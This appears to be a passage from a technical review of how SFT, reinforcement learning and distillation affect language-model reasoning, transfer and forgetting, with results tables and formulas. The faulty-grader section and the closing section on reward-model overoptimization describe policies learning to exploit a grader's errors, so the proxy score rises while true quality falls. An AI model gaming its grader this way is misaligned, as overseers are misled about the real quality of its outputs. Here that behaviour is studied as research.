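In the card game and Sokoban, more SFT on bare answers made transfer worse. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that more SFT on long reasoning eventually improved it. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems, using a larger model's solutions that a checker had accepted. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics, but its scores elsewhere had risen little or fallen. With further passes, its scores in coding, science and instruction-following recovered and rose above the base model's.

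They then compared three schedules with 640 updates each. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the base model scored 44.1%. One pass through all the problems raised this to only 46.8%. Eight passes through an eighth of the problems, with the same batch size, raised it to 59.9%. Eight passes through all the problems, with larger batches, raised it to 63.3%. A study that stops after one pass can therefore underestimate how well SFT transfers. Very aggressive training, with 16 passes and a high, constant learning rate, eventually lowered all scores.

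Transfer also depended on the quality of the solutions. Training the same model on NuminaMath, a collection of lower-quality mathematics solutions, cut its coding score from 37.5% to 20.4%, while training on the checked solutions raised it to 55.1%. Even checked reasoning about a simple arithmetic game raised the coding score to 43.8%, which suggests that habits such as backtracking transfer between subjects. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters improved much less at coding after training on the checked mathematics solutions, from 29.1% to 31.0%. These experiments varied only SFT, so they show that its transfer depends on the conditions, but they don't show whether RL would have done better under the same conditions.

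### Changing the loss

Wu and colleagues blamed the SFT loss instead. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), gives less weight to unlikely reference tokens. It beat SFT on average in mathematics for all five models they tested. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, averaged 21.3% before training, 23.6% after SFT and 37.2% after DFT. On AIME 2024, SFT lowered that model's score from 6.7% to 2.5%, and DFT raised it to 8.6%.

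They compared DFT with reinforcement learning on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model:

| Method | What it learned from | Average on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Reference solutions | 18.0% |
| DFT | Reference solutions | 31.6% |
| DPO | Pairs of the model's own answers | 23.2% |
| SFT | The model's own correct answers | 24.0% |
| PPO | Verdicts on fresh answers | 28.7% |
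| GRPO | Verdicts on fresh answers | 32.0% |
| DFT | The model's own correct answers | 35.4% |

The model generated its own answers by attempting each of 100,000 questions four times, and a checker kept about 140,000 correct ones. DFT's best result therefore also used a verifier, but only to filter answers before training. The comparison covers one small model, and GRPO compared only four answers per question.

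Part of DFT's advantage may come from low-quality reference solutions. Wu and colleagues trained on NuminaMath solutions, the same collection that lowered scores in the experiments by Ren and colleagues. Li and colleagues, who also used NuminaMath, got a similar improvement by keeping the ordinary loss and ignoring every reference token with a probability below 0.2. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 22.7% to 38.2%, while a loss equivalent to DFT reached 36.5%. Much of the benefit seems to come from not training the model to copy tokens it gives a low probability, and the benefit may be smaller with better solutions.

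DFT works badly when the model needs to learn tokens it finds unlikely. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, SFT raised the model's score from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly found that DFT is less sensitive than SFT to the difficulty of its data but fits very complex data poorly. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a theoretical reason. DFT gives more weight to demonstrations that the model already finds probable, which makes them more probable still, so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data.

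### Matching the number of examples

SFT usually trains on one solution per question, while GRPO trains on a group of attempts. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this explains the difference in transfer. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, using eight attempts per question. Its average mathematics score rose from 42.7 to 50.9, and its average score on twelve other reasoning tests rose from 33.8 to 43.8.

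They then trained copies of the base model by SFT on solutions from this RL-trained model, from the larger Qwen3-14B, or from both. With one correct solution per question, SFT did about as well as RL in mathematics but worse on the other tests. The amount of data changed this:

- With about 39,000 correct solutions, the number of correct attempts during RL, SFT came close to RL on the other tests.
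- With a further 98,000 solutions that ended in wrong answers, which brought the total to the number of attempts in RL, SFT roughly matched RL. This version also used about as much computation for its updates.
- With the same total, and 90% of the solutions from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, SFT did better than RL.

Imitating wrong answers helped, which is surprising because GRPO lowers the probability of such answers. Hou and colleagues suggest that many wrong answers contain correct intermediate steps. They also had a language model label the methods used in the solutions, and found that larger datasets covered more of the rare methods. On the other reasoning tests, models trained on more data used these rare methods more often and solved more questions with them.

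The SFT model still depended on RL, because most of its best training data came from a model trained with RL. The study shows that imitation can pass on what a model learned through RL, including its transfer to other subjects, if there are enough examples. Solutions from the RL-trained model also worked better as training data than those from the stronger Qwen3-14B, perhaps because they were closer to what the base model would write.

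Differences in scores on the other tests may partly reflect output format rather than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, random guessing would score about 10%. The base model scored 9.2% and the RL-trained model 45.7%, but the model trained to copy one Qwen3-14B solution per question scored 1.1%, which suggests that the grader could not find a valid answer in most of its outputs.

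### Diagnosing failed training runs

In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) asked how much RL adds once a model has learned from very good demonstrations. They built a benchmark of 1,877 artificial cases of AI training runs that went wrong. Each case gives the run's settings and excerpts from its logs. The model has to name the fault, calculate quantities such as the true batch size, and correct the settings. A program checks each part and gives a total score between 0 and 1.

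In a pilot, one pass through 1,200 demonstrations raised the score of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a hard set of cases from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 updates of GRPO without demonstrations left it at 0.314. Sagtani and Garg then changed their question from which method learns better to what RL adds after SFT. Before the main experiment, they wrote down which models they would train, which differences they would test and how they would describe the results. For example, they would call an effect of less than about one point "modest but measurable" at most. This is called pre-registration, and it stops researchers from choosing the most favourable analysis after seeing the data. They also held back cases with new wording and new variants of the faults until the main experiment.

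The main experiment used two passes of SFT and 60 updates of GRPO:

| Cases | Base model | RL only | SFT | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.309 | 0.325 | 0.828 | 0.830 |
| New wording and variants | 0.340 | 0.370 | 0.855 | 0.858 |

The pre-registered tests covered cases that involve calculations or interacting faults. On a 100-point scale, adding RL to SFT raised the score for these cases by 0.22 points in the hard set (95% confidence interval −0.06 to +0.51), so the gain could be zero. On the cases with new wording and variants, it raised the score by 0.33 points (+0.02 to +0.68). The interval accounts for the choice of cases but not for random variation between training runs, since Sagtani and Garg trained each model only once. The second gain is therefore weak evidence that RL helped, though it strongly suggests that any benefit from this run was small.

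SFT had left 17.2 points to gain on the hard set. Sagtani and Garg propose that RL gained so little because the remaining errors were the same in every answer. They asked the SFT model to answer each case three times. On 95 of the 160 hard cases where it fell short of a perfect score, all three answers got the same score.

If all eight answers in a group miss the same part and score 0.75, the model learns nothing from the case under GRPO, just as it would if all eight failed completely. This is easy to overlook because an average score of 0.75 looks like enough success to learn from. A demonstration of the missing part could correct the error directly.

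This explanation also fits how little the model changed during RL, with its average score differing on only 17 of the 200 hard cases. But it remains a hypothesis, because Sagtani and Garg measured the agreement on test cases rather than in the training groups, and two answers with different mistakes can get the same partial score. They suggest testing the idea with cases that the trained model gets right only some of the time, where RL should help more.

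The design also favoured SFT in several ways. The demonstrations were perfect because they came from the program that had created the cases. The model had only 3 billion parameters. The RL stage was short, with 7,680 answers in total (eight to each of 16 questions per update), while DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million. The new wording and variants were also a milder change than a new subject would have been. RL added almost nothing under these conditions, but a longer run or poorer demonstrations could change that result.

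### Where combining the methods helped more

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gain from RL after SFT in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and then ran GRPO for 500 updates. RL raised the average on six mathematics tests from 52.2% to 57.0%, and on three tests of science and general knowledge from 52.4% to 59.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the mathematics average from 33.9% to 43.7%. They trained each model three times with different random seeds, and on Qwen the gains were several times larger than the variation between runs.

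The study mainly checked claims that SFT followed by RL does worse than "mixed-policy" methods, which combine demonstrations with the model's own attempts. Many of the earlier comparisons had run SFT with faulty software. To save memory, the software split each batch into parts, but a bug let only the first part affect the update. A second, less harmful bug weighted solutions of different lengths incorrectly. Fixing both raised the average SFT score on six tests from 48.3% to 54.0%. This 5.7-point gain exceeds the 4.8 points that RL added in mathematics, so a bug of this kind could decide a comparison between SFT and RL. With the bugs fixed, SFT followed by RL beat the best mixed-policy method in mathematics by 3.8 points.

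A shortened version with only 50 RL updates also beat every mixed method in mathematics. The small number of updates therefore cannot by itself explain Sagtani and Garg's result, although the number of answers per update can differ greatly between studies.

SFT can also do much worse than RL. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) divided 20,000 training examples between SFT and RL for a model that predicts what proteins do. The paper measured success by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false predictions. On unfamiliar cases, the model scored 0.318 when all the examples were used for SFT and 0.795 when all were used for RL. It scored 0.969 when 4,000 were used for SFT and the rest for RL, and every mixture did better than either method alone.

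When training combines SFT and RL, the exact proportions often matter little. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, trained models with up to 14 billion parameters, mostly using DPO after SFT and sometimes GRPO. For models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, 55% to 75% of the possible range of proportions scored within 10% of the best result on most tasks. They measured the budget in annotated examples rather than computation because a human-written example costs $0.50 to $1, thousands of times as much as training on it. This reasoning suits tasks that need human annotation, but when a program can check answers, RL needs far less annotation and computation becomes the larger cost.

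*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) presents a mathematical model of training with limited computation. In this model, SFT alone outperforms RL alone when the compute budget is small, because RL earns almost no reward for a long time at the start. With a larger budget, RL alone outperforms SFT alone because it avoids the noise in the demonstrations. Using both is best throughout the compute-limited range.

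### How the designs differed

The studies' results differ partly because their setups favored different methods. SFT appears to adapt poorly when it is trained on bare answers under a fixed rule, but RL can add little when SFT has exact answers to nearly identical tasks. No study independently varied demonstration quality, starting success rate, length of RL and type of test shift, so the table cannot show how much each one matters.

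| Study | Demonstrations | Starting success | Amount of RL | Shift between training and test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Expert answers without long reasoning | 11.5% on the new card rule, after initial SFT | Same computation as SFT | New rules, card colours and cities | RL gained accuracy and SFT lost it |
| Lin and colleagues | Bare answers, or reasoning from an RL-trained model | Too low for RL without brief SFT | Up to 100 passes through the data | New rules and harder puzzles | SFT with reasoning and varied prompts beat RL on most tests |
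| Wu and colleagues | NuminaMath solutions, or the model's own correct answers | 15.9% in mathematics | Four answers per question | Other mathematics tests | GRPO beat SFT; DFT on the model's own answers beat GRPO |
| Hou and colleagues | Solutions from an RL-trained model and a larger model | 42.7% in mathematics | About 138,000 answers | From mathematics to other reasoning | SFT matched RL when it had as many examples |
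| Limozin and colleagues | Checked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% in mathematics, after SFT | 500 updates | From mathematics to science and general knowledge | RL after SFT added 4.8 points in mathematics and 7.5 elsewhere |
| Sagtani and Garg | Exact answers from the program that made the tasks | 0.309, or 0.828 after SFT | 60 updates, 7,680 answers | New wording and variants of the same tasks | RL after SFT added 0.2 to 0.3 points |

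## What each method changes in a trained model

The controlled comparisons mostly scored one answer per question. An increase in this score can mean that the model solves problems it could never solve before, or only that it more reliably solves problems it already solved occasionally. The score also doesn't measure whether training damaged older skills.

### New abilities or better selection

Researchers try to separate the two possibilities with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

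pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@k at a large k estimates how many problems a model can solve at all, which is its coverage of correct answers. The score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. Suppose one model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@100 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. Another model always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest, so it scores 80% on both measures. The second model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the first solves more problems when each model gets 32 or more attempts per problem.

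*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

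Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not teach it new ways to reason. On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the RL-trained model solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, although this measurement covered only two problems.

With enough attempts, a model can guess a correct number, so Yue and colleagues read the successful answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one soundly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and for 5 of 6 in AIME 2024. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes this. It counts an answer as correct only if another language model also accepts the reasoning, and its manual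 inspection found that the base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. The judging model can make mistakes too. Programming problems are harder to solve by guessing, and Yue and colleagues found the same crossover there as in mathematics.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, suggest that coverage can shrink because hard questions rarely affect a GRPO update, while updates from easier questions in the same batch can make the rare correct answers to hard ones even rarer. They sampled 256 answers to each test question from a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after RL. Of the questions the model had answered correctly 65 to 128 times before RL, 83% moved into the next range up. Of the 18 it had answered correctly one to four times, three dropped to zero correct answers.

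Those three are weak evidence of damage. If a model solves a question in 2 of 256 attempts on average, about 13% of new sets of 256 attempts will contain no correct answer, even with no training in between. Pass@256 on the whole test set fell only slightly, from 97.2% to 97.0%.

### Tasks the base model fails

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming tasks that the base model never solved but learned to solve through RLVR, which should not happen if RLVR can only select among existing solutions. Training began with partial credit for the share of tests a program passed, which gave GRPO a signal even when no program passed them all. At the end of this stage, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Training then switched to a reward for complete success only. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates before rising sharply, and the final pass@k was nearly 100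 percentage points above the starting model's. The result depended on a verifier that could recognise partly correct programs.

RLVR can also teach a model to solve some problems while it loses the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable share became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but the model lost the ability to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly cancelled the gains. When only problems with no success in eight attempts could affect the updates, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found similar losses on the training problems. In mathematics, the model kept learning to solve new problems but lost enough others to hold back pass@1 and lower pass@32. Pass@k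 can therefore fall even while a model learns to solve new problems.

If a model's success rate on a problem rises from zero after training, that doesn't prove the training gave it a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of the problems that seemed unsolvable before training were probably just very hard.

Other experiments test whether RL can teach a model to combine skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, the models solved puzzles with more numbers than in training and wrote expressions with structures they had not practised. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) first taught a 1-billion-parameter model two separate skills by SFT, then used RL on tasks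 that needed both. The model solved 36.9% of unfamiliar combinations, compared with 10.5% for a model trained by SFT directly on the combined tasks.

*OMEGA* (2025) found much less. RL raised accuracy on one type of geometry problem by nearly 70 points, from 13%, but accuracy mostly rose by 6 points or less on problems that combined two separately practised skills, and it stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. The results may differ because the models in *OMEGA* practised each skill separately, while the RL stage in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* rewarded the model for combining them.

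### The dispute in 2026

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both patterns in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen (14 billion parameters) and Gemma (12 billion) models on 48,000 mathematics problems and sampled up to 1,024 answers per test question. Usually, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL raised the Qwen model's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on one programming benchmark. They also cite an earlier study in which longer RL training broadened coverage, a possibility that Yue and colleagues had left open.

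Cheng and colleagues then compared the approaches used in the answers. For each of 240 questions, they sampled 16 answers from the Qwen model before RL and 16 after, and had a language model identify the approach in each. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used an approach that none of the base model's 16 answers to that question used. On one programming problem, for example, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the RL-trained model's answers used a faster binary search.

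Sixteen samples can easily miss an approach that the base model has, and will miss one with a probability of 5% about 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL can broaden coverage just by changing how often the model picks each strategy. If training raises the probability of a working strategy from 0.01% to 1%, pass@1024 rises from about 10% to almost 100%, even though the model already had the strategy before training.

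Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, since a language model gives almost every text some probability above zero. In practice, a success rate of one in ten thousand is close to useless, and raising it to one in a hundred makes the problem solvable.

Measurements inside models have not settled what RL changes. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were nearly inactive early in RL and clearly active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed the model's output probabilities but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. Both findings could be right because they concern different parts of a model's computation.

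### When distillation adds ability

Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved far more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Kim and colleagues asked whether such a model improves by learning the teacher's way of reasoning or by gaining knowledge it lacked. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's solutions, but only for questions the small model had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 60% to 68%, but the base model caught up at large numbers of attempts, as it does after RLVR.

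By contrast, DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size, trained on the 800,000 examples from R1's pipeline, solved 70.0% of AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts. The base model solved 56.7% within 256 attempts and no more with 512. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation adds ability only when the teacher's answers contain new knowledge.

Their experiment cannot isolate the effect of knowledge, though, because their own model learned from at most 30,000 solutions and from a different teacher. The amount of data could also explain the difference. The gap between 70.0% and 56.7% is four problems on a 30-problem test. The safer conclusion is that a teacher's solutions to problems the student can already solve may improve only the student's reliability.

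*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines the two methods. It uses pass@k to find problems at the edge of the model's ability, gives teacher guidance on these, and then applies RL. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models.

### Forgetting

Training on a new task often damages old skills, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared how much SFT and RL forget when they reach the same score on the new task. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. Because forgetting depends on the training settings, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old skills. As the new skill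 improved, scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast in *Retaining by Doing*. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B include REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm than GRPO, and are in percentage points. The loss is the average fall in accuracy on other tasks, so a negative number is a small improvement.

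| Training task | SFT: gain / loss | REINFORCE: gain / loss | GRPO: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

The explanation in *RL's Razor* is that RL finds a solution close to the starting model, as measured by the KL divergence between the starting and trained models' outputs on the new task. In the primes example, the model began with probability 0.1 for the reference solution, 0.6 for the pairing solution and 0.3 for wrong answers. The nearest policy that is always right drops the wrong answers and keeps the ratio between the two solutions, so their probabilities become 0.14 and 0.86. Its divergence from the starting model is ln(1/0.7) = 0.36. A policy that always writes the reference solution is also always right,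 but its divergence is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the policy gradient converges to the nearest policy that is always right. In the model that Cheng and colleagues analyse, RL without a KL penalty goes further and keeps only the correct strategies that were most probable at the start. In the example, only the pairing solution remains, and the divergence is 0.51, still far below 2.30.

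To test whether divergence predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell whether a handwritten digit is even or odd. If the digit was even, the network could answer with any even digit, so many policies were perfect. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify. Divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used, while the size of the change in the network's parameters explained at most 58%. For the language models, divergence explained 71%.

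SFT was also trained on labels calculated to make the network perfectly accurate with the least possible divergence, and it then forgot even less than RL. So when SFT forgot more than RL in this experiment, the cause was the source of its labels, not the imitation loss itself.

On the science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues found that GRPO forgot less than SFT because it trained on the model's own answers (on-policy data), not because it pushed down wrong ones. RL that learned only from the model's own correct answers retained old skills about as well as GRPO, while a method that used wrong answers written by another model forgot about as much as SFT.

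Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion. They also ruled out the KL penalty as an explanation, since GRPO forgot no more without it, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. SFT on correct answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but SFT on answers sampled again from the updated model before each pass through the data caused little or none. This takes much less compute than sampling before every update.

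Divergence predicts forgetting less reliably than the first results suggested. Chen and colleagues found that the link did not always hold. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six measurements per combination of model and task. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the RL-trained model moved further from its starting point than the SFT model but still retained more.

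RL does not always preserve old skills. Cheng and colleagues trained their Qwen and Gemma models on identical mathematics problems, and on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. SFT did more damage overall, but the Qwen model trained with SFT beat both RL-trained versions on GPQA Diamond.

Developers can also reduce forgetting in SFT by mixing in old data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model with one component for old behaviour and one for new. SFT on new data alone drives the weight of the old component to zero, even though the model could represent both behaviours. If a fifth of the data is old, the old component ends up with a fifth of the weight.

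### A teacher that scores every token

In on-policy distillation, the student generates the answers, as in RL, but a teacher model scores them. Each token gets the advantage described for *GLM-5*, which is positive if the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does.

The October 2025 article *On-Policy Distillation*, from Thinking Machines Lab, describes a student model that is asked how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan and treats the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalise the tokens that begin this mistaken line of thought. The wrong final answer receives almost no penalty because it follows naturally from the text before it.

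The article cites results from the developers of Qwen3, who started from a model already trained on a teacher's solutions and then continued in two ways:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the teacher's text | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher with a tenth of the computation. Thinking Machines Lab later used it to raise an 8-billion-parameter model from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024 in about 150 updates. Extrapolating from shorter runs, the lab estimates that SFT would have needed 9 to 30 times as much computation. None of these comparisons include the computation used to train the teacher.

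A further experiment removed the advantage of a stronger teacher. Thinking Machines Lab trained a base model with RL on mathematics problems, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. RL took 70 updates, while the copy reached the same AIME score in fewer than 10 and used 50 to 100 times less computation overall. This suggests that most of the computation in RL goes into finding which behaviour succeeds, and that a teacher can pass on that behaviour with much less computation once the verifier has identified it.

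On-policy distillation can also restore lost skills. Training a model on company documents mixed with ordinary conversations raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original model as the teacher then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the company-knowledge score to 41%.

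### On-policy data with everything else fixed

These comparisons still change several things at once. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) kept the teacher, the number of updates and the other settings the same, and varied only whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. Students with about 1 billion parameters learned medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning from teachers with 8 billion.

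On-policy data made almost no difference to the best average accuracy, which was 72% when the student generated the training text and 73% when the teacher did. Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate, which scales the size of each update. At the lower rate, average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, they fell by 11 to 14 points, whether the student or the teacher had generated the text.

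The direction of the KL divergence mattered more for accuracy, which stayed between 71% and 73% in every setting with forward KL but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it penalises the student for giving a low probability to any token that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL, the usual choice for on-policy distillation, weights tokens by the student's probability. If the teacher gives two possible tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the student gives one of them only 0.001, forward KL pushes that token's score up with a strength of 0.499, compared with 0.007 for reverse KL.

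On-policy data raised accuracy by 10% to 15% on arithmetic puzzles harder than those in training. This advantage did not reliably last through a further stage of RLVR, after which some students that had learned from the teacher's text reached the highest scores. On-policy distillation also did best in a test with longer solutions, but Piskorz and colleagues ran each version of that test only once.

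This weakens the claim that on-policy data prevents forgetting, but it doesn't overturn the earlier results. *RL's Razor* compared the best trade-offs across many settings, so a poor choice of learning rate is unlikely to explain its findings. Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting in SFT, but the model then scored lower on the new task. The targets also differed, because Piskorz and colleagues gave the student the full probabilities of a teacher from the same model family. Such targets may change the student less than single reference answers written by an unrelated model.

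### What remains for the verifier

SFT can achieve much of RL's accuracy advantage when its training outputs come from an RL-trained model, but that model was itself trained with a verifier. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) reports an average of 46.3% after SFT on reference solutions and 71.5% after RL. SFT on filtered answers from the RL-trained model reached 66.8%, closing about four fifths of the gap. Kim and colleagues made a similar comparison with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that began at 62.6% on MATH-500 and reached 74.8% after RL. SFT on the base model's own correct answers raised it to only 63.4%, while SFT on the RL-trained model's correct answers raised it to 74.2%.

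Both sets of answers passed the same check, so checking the base model's outputs once was not enough. Repeated sampling and checking during RL had produced better answers, which another model could then learn by imitation. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that RL created answers absent from the base model. The result could also mean that RL made rare good answers common, since up to eight correct samples per question would mostly miss answers that were rare in the base model.

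How an algorithm uses the results of a correctness check also matters. In the Countdown results from *Retaining by Doing*, REINFORCE and GRPO both trained the model on its own outputs with the same check, but GRPO produced about eight times the gain.

By contrast, retaining old skills does not seem to require a verifier. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) give a model a demonstration and use it to teach a copy that answers without one. The copy learns from its own outputs, and nothing checks whether they are correct. It learned new tasks better than a model trained with SFT on the same demonstrations, and it forgot substantially less.

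## Experiments with faulty graders

Reinforcement learning can succeed with a grader that makes mistakes. Suppose a grader accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share g of correct ones, and that these errors are random. If a model answers correctly with probability p, then

expected reward = p × (1 − g) + (1 − p) × f = f + (1 − f − g) × p.

The more accurate model therefore still scores higher whenever f + g is below 1.

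By contrast, a model that imitates reference outputs also learns their errors. If 10% of the references are wrong and the model imitates them perfectly, 10% of its answers will be wrong, however long it trains. In principle, then, a poor grader can produce a better model than good demonstrations can, but only if the grader's errors are random. If the model can learn which wrong answers the grader accepts, training makes those answers more common, and imitation may be the better choice.

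### How much random error training tolerates

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse random grading errors in a simplified model of GRPO. As long as f + g is below 1, the probability of a wrong answer falls towards zero in the long run, and grading errors change only the speed of learning. Late in training, doubling the number of updates cuts the remaining probability of a wrong answer to a quarter if the grader is perfect, but only to a half if it rejects some correct answers. Rad and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs with graders of varying quality. Learning reversed when f + g was above 1, as the analysis predicts.

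False acceptances and false rejections differ in how much harm they do, even when f + g is the same. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so in a large group the average advantages of correct and wrong answers differ by (1 − f − g) divided by that standard deviation. On a question the model solves 5% of the time, the difference is 4.59 with a perfect verifier. It drops to 3.81 if the verifier rejects 30% of correct answers, and to 1.48 if it accepts 30% of wrong ones, because wrong answers are so common here that false acceptances far outnumber real successes. On a question the model solves 95% of the time, false rejections reduce the difference more than false acceptances do.

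The coding experiments fit this pattern. At f + g = 0.7, Gupta and Joshi report a final score of 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. Even 16.0 is well below the clean score, so errors that only slow learning can still substantially lower the final score when training has a fixed length.

Some models tolerate a lot of noise. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were clean. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning. In another study, which used a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

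Wrong answer keys are a more realistic fault. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some correct answers in the key with the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the key corrupted, most of the seven combinations of model and subject did about as well as with a clean key. A study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that a similar kind of error steadily lowered performance, by 1.5 points with 10% of the key wrong and by 9.8 points with all of it wrong.

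These experiments mostly compare faulty rewards with clean ones, not with imitation, so they do not show the error rate at which imitation becomes preferable. The closest result to a threshold in the survey is for language models used as judges. Training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. This is only a rough guide, because two graders with the same accuracy can lead to very different results.

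### Optimising against a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was an early systematic study of how a policy gets worse while its reward rises. Having people judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, called the gold score, as the true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

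The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d × (α − β × log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one. The constant α describes the initial improvement and β the later damage. Under this formula, the whole gain disappears once the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak, whatever the two constants are.

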